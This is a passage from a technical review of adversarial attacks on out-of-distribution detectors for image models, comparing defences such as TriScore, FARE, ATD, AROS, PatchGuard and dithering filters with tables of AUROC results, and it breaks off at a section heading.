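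The gap between scores on natural OOD images and attacked images is widest for detectors that compare embeddings with stored ID features. Averaged over the four classifiers, CADRef, ViM and k-NN score 26 to 28 points lower on attacked images. This may be because a successful attack moves a cat's embedding in among those of real dogs. The embedding then has close ID neighbours, so a detector that measures closeness is less likely to reject it.

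The average over ten attacks also hides the hardest cases. On ViT-B/16, none of the 16 detectors reaches 54.1% against C&W or DeepFool, the two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The average also counts some attacks almost twice. APGD-CE is one component of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and their results are within 0.3 points of each other for every detector on every classifier.

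The absolute values also depend on details of the attack. For the energy detector on a ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, Lorenz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.1%, while Gursoy and Mansard report 49.4%. More or larger steps could explain the lower value, because they raise the wrong class's logit further, but the cause is unknown. It is therefore safest to compare detectors within a single study.

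### Testing the area around an image

PRO, a detector from 2025, uses perturbations for defence. Starting from each incoming image, it searches nearby for the point where the classifier's confidence is lowest, and judges the image by the confidence at that point. In terms of an OOD score,

$$S_{\text{PRO}}(x)=\max_{\delta}\,S(x+\delta)$$

with $\delta$ kept small. The defender is in effect running a weak ID→OOD attack on every image, in the hope that the confidence of OOD images drops more easily than that of ID images.

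Under attack, PRO ranks first among the 15 existing detectors on ResNet-50 and RegNet, and third on ViT-B/16. Its lowest average on any of the four classifiers is 59.4%, which is higher than any other existing detector's lowest average. PRO requires an extra search for each image.

TriScore avoids the search by combining three signals that it can compute directly. The first is the energy of the logits, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on ID images because some classes receive high logits regardless of the image.

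The second estimates how close the decision is to changing. Let $a_{(1)}\ge a_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the logits in descending order and $z$ the embedding. The margin is the lead of the top logit over the average of the next four:

$$\Delta = a_{(1)}-\frac14\sum_{i=2}^{5}a_{(i)},\qquad S_{\text{boundary}}=-\log\frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert\nabla_z\Delta\rVert^2}$$

If the margin shrank at a constant rate, $\Delta/\lVert\nabla_z\Delta\rVert$ would be the distance the embedding has to move before the margin reaches zero. A small distance gives a high score. Two images with the same margin can have different scores if the margin falls more steeply for one of them. TriScore averages the score over the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped version.

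The third signal measures how much the class probabilities differ between the original and the other two versions. An attacked image that the classifier confidently labels "dog" may have a typical energy, but mirroring or rescaling the image along with its perturbation can make the label unstable.

TriScore expresses each signal in standard deviations from its ID average. It then gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the image in question. If $s_j$ is a standardised signal and $r_j$ the amount by which it exceeds a high percentile of its ID values, the final score is

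$$S(x)=\sum_j w_j s_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}$$

Setting this up takes at most 5,000 ID images and no OOD or adversarial examples.

### A gain of about one point

TriScore has the highest average AUROC under attack on all four classifiers. On ViT-B/16 it leads GEN by 1.09 points. Gursoy and Mansard resampled the test images 500 times and found a 95% interval of 0.71 to 1.50 points, so the lead is not due to their choice of images. The lead is 6.6 points on ResNet-50, 1.9 on RegNet and 0.4 on Swin-T.

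The tradeoff is weaker detection of natural OOD images. On ViT-B/16, TriScore's AUROC for these images is 80.00%, compared with 83.82% for GEN. An operator who expects mostly natural OOD images and few attacks would do better with GEN.

The choice of signals seems to matter less than combining several. Gursoy and Mansard also merged the rankings of GEN, k-NN and MSP, which gave AUROCs of 64.5% on ViT-B/16 and 69.7% on Swin-T, above TriScore's 63.1% and 65.9%. Unlike TriScore, that combination requires storing and searching the embeddings of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

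It is unclear how much each signal contributes, because the paper's two tests give conflicting results. In one test, the boundary signal alone has an average AUROC under attack of 59.5% across the four classifiers, and the consistency signal alone has 61.2%. In the other, the averages are 63.2% for the boundary signal and 55.4% for the consistency signal.

An AUROC of 63% also has little practical value at an ordinary threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, TriScore flagged 6.4% of attacked images on ViT-B/16, pooled over the attacks, and 13.2% on ResNet-50, where it did best. Attacked images tend to score somewhat higher than typical clean ones, but few score higher than the most difficult 5% of clean images. The boundary signal in particular responds to clean images that are hard to classify, and it predicts the classifier's ordinary mistakes about as well as MSP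 does.

### An attacker who also lowers the score

In an appendix, Gursoy and Mansard gave the attacker full knowledge of TriScore. The attacker now wants a wrong label and a low OOD score at the same time. At each of 40 PGD steps, the attack follows the sign of

$$\frac{\nabla_x(-\log p_y)}{\lVert\nabla_x(-\log p_y)\rVert}-\lambda\,\frac{\nabla_x S}{\lVert\nabla_x S\rVert}$$

Both gradients have length one, so $\lambda$ alone sets the balance between the two aims. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker ignores the detector. The budget is 4/255.

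The boundary signal contains a gradient, so differentiating it exactly would require second derivatives. To avoid these, the attack recalculates the denominator $\lVert\nabla_z\Delta\rVert^2$ at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the attack gradient.

The table gives the share of 2,000 ImageNet images per classifier that end up with a wrong label and also pass the detector, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images:

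| Classifier | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |

On ViT-B/16, an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account, succeeds 86.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the ordinary attack. The detector is most robust to the ordinary attack on Swin-T, but the adaptive attack also has its highest success rate there, at 99.3%. Robustness to the ordinary attack therefore does not predict robustness to the adaptive one. The adaptive attack's success drops sharply at $\lambda$ = 2 and above, most likely because it concentrates on lowering the detector score and no longer changes the label.

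ViT-B/16 resists the attack slightly better than the other classifiers, but this is weak evidence of an advantage. The attack changed the label of 99.7% of the images that ViT-B/16 had labelled correctly, so the attack's remaining failures come from the detector's score. Gursoy and Mansard ran a single search per image, without restarts and with an approximate gradient, so a more thorough search might close the gap.

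Switching to a simpler detector would not help. Images computed to evade TriScore also got past MSP, energy, the maximum logit, GEN and one gradient-based detector at least 99% of the time. This check did not include PRO or the detectors that compare embeddings. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claim to attackers who don't. The result is consistent with a theoretical argument that detecting adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

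The values at $\lambda = 0$ are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If this attack fools Swin-T on nearly every image, as the adaptive version does, the detector must have flagged about 84% of them. That would put the AUROC at 79% or more, but TriScore's highest AUROC on Swin-T under any of the ten attacks is 70.7%. The 40-step attack apparently produces images that are much easier to detect than those in the main comparison. The size of the jump from 33.2% to 86.5% is therefore uncertain, but the 86.5% does not depend on the starting value.

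### Unrecognisable images with the right label

The attacks so far keep the picture recognisable and change its label. Borji's attack does the reverse. It minimises the classification loss under the condition

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\ge\varepsilon_\ell$$

so that $\varepsilon_\ell$ is a minimum size for the perturbation instead of a maximum. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\varepsilon_\ell$ = 1 corresponds to a typical change of about 5 brightness levels per pixel value, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ = 16 to about 74.

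In a small pilot, five participants recognised 85% of the clean images but only 8% of those at $\varepsilon_\ell$ = 16. For most of the rest, they chose "cannot tell". A ResNet-18 still gave every image at $\varepsilon_\ell$ = 16 its original label with nearly 100% confidence. A system that accepts these images acts on pictures without meaningful content, even though its measured accuracy on them is perfect.

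With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, MSP and energy flagged none of these images at any perturbation size. The attacker's objective guarantees this for MSP, because minimising $-\log p_y$ pushes the top probability towards 1 and so pushes $S_{\text{MSP}}=-\max_k p_k$ towards its minimum. MSP and energy also failed completely on ImageNet images with a pretrained ResNet-152. The plain Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of these, and it had flagged every CIFAR-10 image on the ResNet-18.

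However, the Mahalanobis detector on the ResNet-18 already flagged every image at $\varepsilon_\ell$ = 1, where people still recognised 88% of them and the classifier's label was correct, so it was not responding to the loss of content. It seems to detect the trace that the optimisation leaves in the embedding, as it did with PGD in Lorenz and colleagues' tests. Borji also found that it caught 98% of ordinary PGD images but only 70% of SVHN's house numbers, which are truly OOD.

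Other distances do not detect this trace. A k-NN detector based on cosine similarity flagged none of the unrecognisable images, because their embeddings still point in nearly the same direction as those of training images. The Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive because it magnifies small deviations in directions where in-distribution embeddings hardly vary.

The adaptive attack, which adds the Mahalanobis distance to the objective, works over a wide range of weights on that term, so an attacker doesn't have to tune the weight carefully. On the ResNet-18, the attacker can raise the weight from 0.001 to 0.02 and still evade the detector completely while keeping the label on 99% of images. The share of images that keep the label falls to 77% at a weight of 0.05 and 16% at 0.1.

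Measuring the distance at two layers of the network gave only slight protection. A detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images when the attacker targeted only the last layer, but the detectors flagged none when the attacker targeted both layers.

One version of the detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, appeared to withstand the adaptive attack only because of how its threshold was set. Borji set the threshold on the same images used to fit the covariance matrices. The detector then flagged every adaptive image, but it also rejected 77% of new clean images. With the threshold set on new images, this version too flagged no adaptive images. To show that a detector resists an attack, a study therefore also needs to measure how often the detector rejects clean images that were not used to fit it.

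### The small vision transformer

Borji repeated these tests on a ViT that he trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs. It has six layers, patches of 4 × 4 pixels and 1.8 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as ViT-Base. It is 83.2% accurate on clean images.

MSP and energy again flagged none of the unrecognisable images, but the Mahalanobis distance did far worse than on the ResNet-18:

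| Minimum perturbation size | Flagged on ResNet-18 | Flagged on the small ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 14% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 8 | 100% | 41% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% |

A weight of 0.001 was again enough to evade the detector, but the range of weights that work was narrower here than on the ResNet-18. At a weight of 0.02, only 66% of the images kept their label.

Borji concludes that the advantage of feature-distance detection depends on architecture and favours convolutional networks. However, the ViT was also about ten points less accurate than the ResNet-18, and it was not pretrained. Fort and colleagues obtained their strong Mahalanobis results on clean images with pretrained ViTs, so a pretrained ViT might flag more adversarial images when the attacker ignores the detector.

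Adversarial training did not stop the adaptive attack. Borji also attacked a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed images, which still classified 45% of images correctly under PGD, compared with none for the ordinary version. With a weight of 0.001, the adaptive attack also cut the Mahalanobis detector's rate on this network from 100% to zero, and every image kept its label.

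## Backbones trained to resist perturbations

Adversarial training did not protect the Mahalanobis detector in Borji's test. But adversarial training prepares a network only for perturbations up to a maximum size, and Borji's attack did not limit their size. Attacks restricted to small perturbations are a fairer test of whether a different backbone can make a simple detector robust.

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most harmful perturbation of it that a short PGD search can find. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, the objective is

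$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)$$

This loss constrains the class probabilities, but a distance-based detector needs the embedding itself to change little when the input is perturbed. One method for CLIP aims to limit that change directly.

### Limiting how far an embedding moves

The earliest adversarially trained version of CLIP's image encoder, TeCoA (2023), keeps the classification loss. It compares a perturbed image with the text embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$ of the ImageNet class names and penalises a wrong match:

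$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_k)}}$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that this loss does not account for classes outside ImageNet, so training can badly distort the embeddings of those classes. They also note that the loss depends only on an embedding's direction, so its length can drift. The first problem matters for OOD detection because OOD classes are by definition outside the ID classes, and the second because the plain Mahalanobis distance depends on length.

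Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs neither labels nor text. It compares the new encoder $f$ with the original one, $f_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The loss is small only if every perturbed version of an image lands near the original embedding of the clean image. This also limits the damage to a nearest-neighbour detector. The distance to a stored vector cannot change by more than the embedding moves, and $f(x)$ and $f(x+\delta)$ both lie within $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)}$ of the same point, so

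$$|S_{k\text{NN}}(x+\delta)-S_{k\text{NN}}(x)|\le 2\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance has no equally simple limit, because it gives some directions much more weight than others. Even for k-NN, the inequality does not guarantee robustness in practice, because training lowers the average loss over ImageNet images and estimates the maximum with ten PGD steps. OOD images may also look quite unlike ImageNet.

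Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of it. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a collection of such questions:

| Image encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
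|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points at the smaller training budget and 6.2 at the larger one, compared with 7.6 and 11.3 for TeCoA. Some robustness extends beyond the training budget. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 still has 23.0% accuracy under perturbations of 4/255, where the original CLIP has 0%. But each of the four encoders loses about half of its clean accuracy under perturbations the size of its own training budget, so they are far from unaffected, though much more robust than the original CLIP.

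*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes TeCoA as prone to overfitting and FARE as a way to avoid this by leaving out the text encoder. It proposes using text again to guide adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, with the aim of zero-shot classification.

### Simple scores on adversarially trained classifiers

For OOD detection itself, the evidence comes mostly from convolutional networks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested the defences that existed in 2022 with the 8/255 attack that defeated their ViT detectors. Several of these defences had looked robust because they had been tested against weak attacks. ALOE, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2020, trains on perturbed ID and OOD images, but it was originally tested with a budget of 1/255. OSAD, which adds denoising layers and a reconstruction task to adversarial training, was originally tested with attacks on its classifier but not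 on its OOD score. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking OSAD's classifier left the detection AUROC at 81.3%, while attacking its OOD score lowered the AUROC to 54.4%.

They retrained every defence at 8/255 and attacked its score at the same budget. In this table, HAT is a variant of adversarial training that gives up less clean accuracy, and ATD is their own method. Each AUROC is the mean over the same eight OOD collections as in their ViT tests:

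| ID data | Training | Detector | Clean | OOD images attacked | ID images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | MSP | 73.5% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 58.6% | 57.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | MSP | 84.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | own | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |
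| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | MSP | 60.3% | 25.0% | 32.4% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | Mahalanobis | 64.9% | 35.7% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | Mahalanobis | 81.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | MSP | 70.1% | 31.7% | 43.8% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | own | 87.7% | 73.9% | 73.4% | 55.3% |

The AUROC of HAT with the Mahalanobis distance stays above 50% when the attacker perturbs only the ID inputs or only the OOD inputs, but drops to about 37% when the attacker perturbs both. Perturbing both raises the ID scores and lowers the OOD scores, so an ID input and an OOD input keep their order only if the original gap between their scores is roughly twice what a one-sided attack would require.

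Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the weakness of adversarially trained classifiers partly to the lack of OOD images in training, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, the detectors should at least withstand perturbations of ID images, which resemble the training images. With ordinary adversarial training, however, the Mahalanobis distance does worse on perturbed ID images (42.9%) than on perturbed OOD images (52.7%). The weakness more likely arises because the training loss protects the label but does not directly limit the distance, so an embedding can move far from its class mean without crossing into another class.

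A method can also be designed to protect against perturbations of only one kind of image. ATOM, an earlier method, trains only against perturbed OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its AUROC is 72.8% when the attacker perturbs OOD images and 8.9% when the attacker perturbs ID images.

The clean cost is harder to judge from this table, because the ViT that scored 99.5% with the Mahalanobis distance on clean CIFAR-10 differs from these classifiers in architecture and pretraining as well. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, compared ordinary and adversarial training more directly, with 1,000 PGD steps, ten random starts and both sides perturbed at 8/255. These are their results for the Mahalanobis distance:

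| ID data | OOD data | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 81.4% | 4.3% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1% | 88.2% | 0.6% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 71.8% | 1.9% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4% | 81.5% | 0.6% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training lowers detection performance by 3 to 17 points on clean images and raises it by 13 to 27 points under attack. Every value under attack is still far below chance, so the detectors remain unusable at this budget.

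### Robust features with a trained detector

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) replaces the simple score with a small network $D$, which estimates the probability that an embedding is ID. The backbone $f$ is a frozen HAT classifier without its last layer. A generator $G$ turns random vectors $u$ into fake embeddings that $D$ should reject, and photographs of food serve as known OOD images:

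$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\log\min_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\log\Big(1-\max_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_u\log\big(1-D(G(u))\big)$$

Each $\delta$ stays within the budget, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The perturbations apply only to real images, because perturbing the generated examples as well made the result worse.

ATD has the highest attacked AUROC in the table, although it faced 100 PGD steps and the other defences only ten. The more useful result for choosing a backbone is what happens when Azizmalayeri and colleagues remove parts of it, with CIFAR-10 as ID:

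| Backbone | Training of $D$ | Clean | OOD images attacked | ID images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | adversarial | 70.6% | 14.7% | 26.3% | 2.9% |
| HAT classifier | ordinary | 94.7% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 51.1% |
| None, $D$ takes images | adversarial | 92.3% | 77.1% | 78.9% | 56.0% |
| HAT classifier | adversarial | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

An adversarially trained detector fails almost completely on ordinary features. An ordinary detector on robust features keeps most of the protection, and a robust detector adds 18 points. Some part of the path from pixels to embedding must therefore resist perturbations. This is a reason to be cautious about any defence that puts a trained correction behind a frozen backbone, such as Khan and Krawczyk's for DINOv2, until someone attacks the whole pipeline.

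### Nearest neighbours on robust ImageNet features

*Killing it with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) presents ZARND, the closest counterpart to k-NN on a frozen foundation model. ZARND uses a ResNet-18 adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, with no training on the new task. Its OOD score is the sum of the distances to the $k$ nearest stored embeddings, not just the distance to the $k$-th.

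The attack follows the gradient of that sum for 100 steps and perturbs both ID and OOD images, with 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. Mirzaei and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. For CIFAR, they treat one class at a time as ID and the others as OOD, and average the results:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean, ordinary pretraining | PGD, ordinary pretraining | Clean, robust pretraining | PGD, robust pretraining | AutoAttack, robust pretraining |
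|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 74.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Head-CT | 2/255 | 90.9% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% | 75.6% |
| Covid-19 | 2/255 | 92.2% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 56.7% | 54.8% |

Changing only the pretraining takes k-NN under attack on CIFAR-10 from complete failure to an AUROC of 62.4%, and lowers its clean AUROC by 4.2 points. This is the best evidence that a simple distance can work on robust features. But the clean loss ranges from 2 points on head scans to 20 on the Covid-19 images. On the defect images of MVTec-AD, detection under attack remains below chance. PatchCore's clean AUROC there is 99.6%, 28 points above ZARND's, because PatchCore compares patches.

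The choice of detector also matters, though less than the pretraining. A Gaussian mixture on the same robust features scores 53.2% on CIFAR-100 under PGD, almost 10 points below k-NN, but 38.5% on MVTec-AD, 8 points above k-NN.

*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) later attacked ZARND on MVTec-AD with a larger budget, 1,000 steps at 8/255, and measured an AUROC of 11.0%, compared with 30.1% at 2/255 in the original paper. Both papers report a clean AUROC of 71.6%, so the set-up was probably the same. On Head-CT, *PatchGuard* reports 9.7%, compared with 80.1% in the original paper. That comparison is unreliable because the clean values also differ (64.3% and 89.0%), which the larger attack budget can't explain.

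An operator of a pretrained vision transformer would want the same experiment run on an adversarially trained ViT, CLIP or DINO encoder, with a k-NN or Mahalanobis score on its embeddings and an attacker who targets that score. ZARND's results come from a ResNet-18, and FARE's main results concern language-model tasks. Neither provides an attacked AUROC for this combination, and the value is hard to estimate because the clean embeddings, the training loss and the architecture all differ.

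### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Averages over many OOD datasets can hide poor performance on near-OOD images. ATD's 69.3% average includes results on handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. When Mirzaei and Mathis tested ATD with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the only OOD dataset, its AUROC under attack was 37.1%. They also tested *RODEO*, a detector that trains on generated OOD images, and their own method, AROS.

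This table puts those results next to ZARND's. All attacks perturb both sides. The budget is 4/255 with 100 steps for ZARND and 8/255 with 1,000 steps for the rest, so ZARND had the easier test:

| Detector | Backbone | CIFAR-10 as ID, clean | CIFAR-10 as ID, attacked | CIFAR-100 as ID, clean | CIFAR-100 as ID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZARND | ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 64.6% | 26.8% |
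| ATD | WideResNet | 82.0% | 37.1% | 57.5% | 12.1% |
| RODEO | CLIP ViT | 75.6% | 37.8% | 61.5% | 29.0% |
| AROS | WideResNet | 88.2% | 80.1% | 74.3% | 67.0% |

Fort's ViT-L/16 reached 98% on clean images with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. All four of these detectors score at least 23 points lower, even before any attack.

AROS is the only detector that performs above chance under attack. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each ID class. It then samples vectors from the low-probability regions of these Gaussians to use as fake OOD embeddings. A further layer moves each embedding according to $dz/dt=h(z)$, where the learned function $h$ gives the velocity at every point. A last layer with orthogonal weight vectors classifies the end points as ID or OOD.

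The purpose of the movement is to undo small displacements. A resting point $z^*$, where $h(z^*)=0$, is stable if nearby points move back towards it. This holds if all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives $J=\nabla h(z^*)$ have negative real parts, and a sufficient condition for that is

$$J_{ii}<0\quad\text{and}\quad |J_{ii}|>\sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\quad\text{for every } i$$

The training loss includes penalties that favour both conditions, as well as a low velocity at the training embeddings. As printed, one penalty is $\exp(-\sum_i J_{ii})$, which is smallest for large positive $J_{ii}$, the opposite of what stability requires. The minus sign is probably a misprint.

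The theorem guarantees that some neighbourhood of a stable point flows back to it, but doesn't give the neighbourhood's size, so an attack at 8/255 may push the embedding outside it. AROS therefore has no certified perturbation budget, and the evidence for its robustness comes from the attacks that Mirzaei and Mathis tried. With CIFAR-10 as ID, AutoAttack lowers the AUROC to 78.9% and an adaptive version lowers it to 76.4%.

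In their control experiments, removing the stability terms from the loss lowers the attacked AUROC from 80.1% to 17.6%. With those terms but an ordinary backbone, it is 56.7%, whereas ATD on ordinary features scored 2.9% in a different test. The stable layer may absorb displacements of an undefended embedding. It could also produce gradients that point PGD in the wrong direction, though the AutoAttack results make this less likely. An attack that pushes the backbone's embedding away from its starting point, as Inkawhich and colleagues did with CLIP, would avoid the layer's gradients and help decide between these explanations.

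On ImageNet-1k, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, AROS scores 84.6% on clean iNaturalist images and 75.3% under attack. CATEX, a detector built on an ordinary CLIP ViT, scores 97.9% on the clean images and 2.0% under attack. AROS is therefore much more robust but less accurate on clean images, where it misranks about 15 in 100 pairs, compared with two for CATEX.

### A vision transformer trained on perturbed defects

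PatchGuard uses a ViT for industrial and medical images, but trains it from scratch. Nafez and colleagues argue that detectors such as PatchCore stay vulnerable even after adversarial training because their training data contain no defects, and so no perturbed defects. PatchGuard therefore creates artificial defects. It uses another network's evidence for the image's class to find a region that belongs to the object, distorts a small rotated rectangle there, and records which pixels it changed. The ViT then learns to label each patch as normal or defective while a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 perturbs the images to raise its loss. The image's OOD score is the average of its highest patch scores.

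The training loss also spreads out the attention. Let $A_{ijk}$ be the weight that output patch $j$ gives to input patch $k$ in the $i$-th attention head, and $N$ the number of patches. The loss includes the term

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le 1/N)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The term is large when a few patches receive nearly all the weight. Nafez and colleagues offer a derivation to show that concentrated attention makes an attack easier. It yields only an upper limit on the size of the perturbation behind a given change, and a higher upper limit does not mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Their experiment is more convincing: including the term raises the attacked AUROC on MVTec-AD from 60.7% to 71.1% and lowers the clean one from 89.3% to 88.1%.

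Each cell in this table gives the clean AUROC and then the AUROC under 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255 on both normal and defective images:

| Dataset | PatchCore | PatchCore, adversarially trained | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 99.1% / 3.9% | 92.3% / 14.3% | 88.1% / 71.1% |
| VisA | 95.1% / 1.7% | 88.4% / 10.8% | 88.5% / 74.3% |
| BTAD (industrial) | 96.9% / 2.4% | 87.1% / 12.7% | 85.3% / 82.1% |
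| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 91.6% / 6.3% | 88.6% / 16.1% | 94.3% / 81.0% |

Adversarial training alone does little for PatchCore's robustness, consistent with the results for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR. PatchGuard keeps most of its clean AUROC under attack, and the strongest of five other kinds of attack on MVTec-AD lowers it to 69.2%. However, PatchGuard is much worse on clean data where detection was nearly perfect. On MVTec-AD, it misranks 12 in 100 clean pairs, compared with 1 in 100 for PatchCore.

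The test used the same perturbation budget as the training, so these figures don't show how the detector would perform under a somewhat stronger attack. They also depend on how closely the artificial defects resemble real ones. With CutPaste, an older method of making the defects, the same pipeline scores 79.1% on clean MVTec-AD images and 60.3% under attack. PatchGuard shows that a vision transformer can learn to resist attacks on its OOD score. Its transformer was not pretrained, however, so the results are only weak evidence of how much of a pretrained embedding's quality on clean images would remain after the same training.

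### Filtering images before a frozen backbone

Operators who cannot retrain a backbone can filter images before passing them to it. Belousov and colleagues recommend this for SigLIP inside PaliGemma because, they argue, adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the whole model. FARE is a counterexample for CLIP, since its adversarially trained encoder works in LLaVA without further training. Filtering still takes far less compute than adversarial training and doesn't require access to the weights.

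Belousov and colleagues tested their filter, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, against an attacker who knows about it. The filter rounds colours, and the gradient of this rounding is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. At each step, the attack rounds the image with a set probability. They tried ten combinations of this probability and the number of levels, and report the worst result for the defence.

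The table gives DINOv2 ViT-S/14's classification accuracy at 3/255 under the attack that transforms blocks of the image, with and without knowledge of the rounding:

| Filter | Clean | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.4% | – |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| 3 levels | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| 3 levels and blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| 4 levels | 93.3% | 55.4% | 45.9% |
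| 4 levels and blur | 90.8% | 77.7% | 75.6% |

With three levels and a blur, the informed attack gains only 2.2 points. However, the attack as described accounts for the rounding but not the blur, which an attacker could easily include because a blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient. The versions without a blur, where the attack models the whole filter more closely, lose 6 to 10 points. Half of the ten combinations also hardly tested the defence, because rounding the image at every step makes the attack so weak that even the undefended DINOv2 can keep 91.6% accuracy. The 77.3% is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under a fully adaptive attack, and possibly a loose one.

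Belousov and colleagues report results for PaliGemma's frozen SigLIP encoder only under uninformed attacks. Under the strongest of these attacks, using three levels without a blur raises accuracy on open-ended questions from 32.7% to 62.2%. On clean images, it lowers this accuracy from 77.1% to 69.2%.

Belousov and colleagues tested image retrieval rather than OOD detection, but retrieval is similar to nearest-neighbour detection because both rank stored images by the similarity of their embeddings. With three levels and a blur, the filter lowers DINOv2 ViT-S/14's mean average precision on clean images from 84.5% to 77.1%. Under the informed attack, the filtered model's precision is 70.8%. Larger backbones tolerate the filter better. With three levels and no blur, ViT-L/14 has a precision of 88.9% under the uninformed attack, about the same as on clean images without a filter, while ViT-S/14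 has 72.0%.

An operator who uses the filter with a k-NN or Mahalanobis detector would also have to pass the stored ID images through it and set a new threshold. Otherwise, the dithering would shift every new embedding away from the stored ones, and the detector could reject valid, unattacked images.

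## Why good separation does not limit an attacker, and when the choice of detector matters

Most of the OOD scores tested so far have the form $S(x)=g(f(x))$, whether the backbone is a fine-tuned ViT, a frozen DINOv2 or an adversarially trained ResNet. The backbone $f$ turns the image $x$ into an embedding, and the detector $g$ turns the embedding into a number. An attacker can change only $x$, so any effect on the score has to pass through both functions.

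### The first-order change in an OOD score

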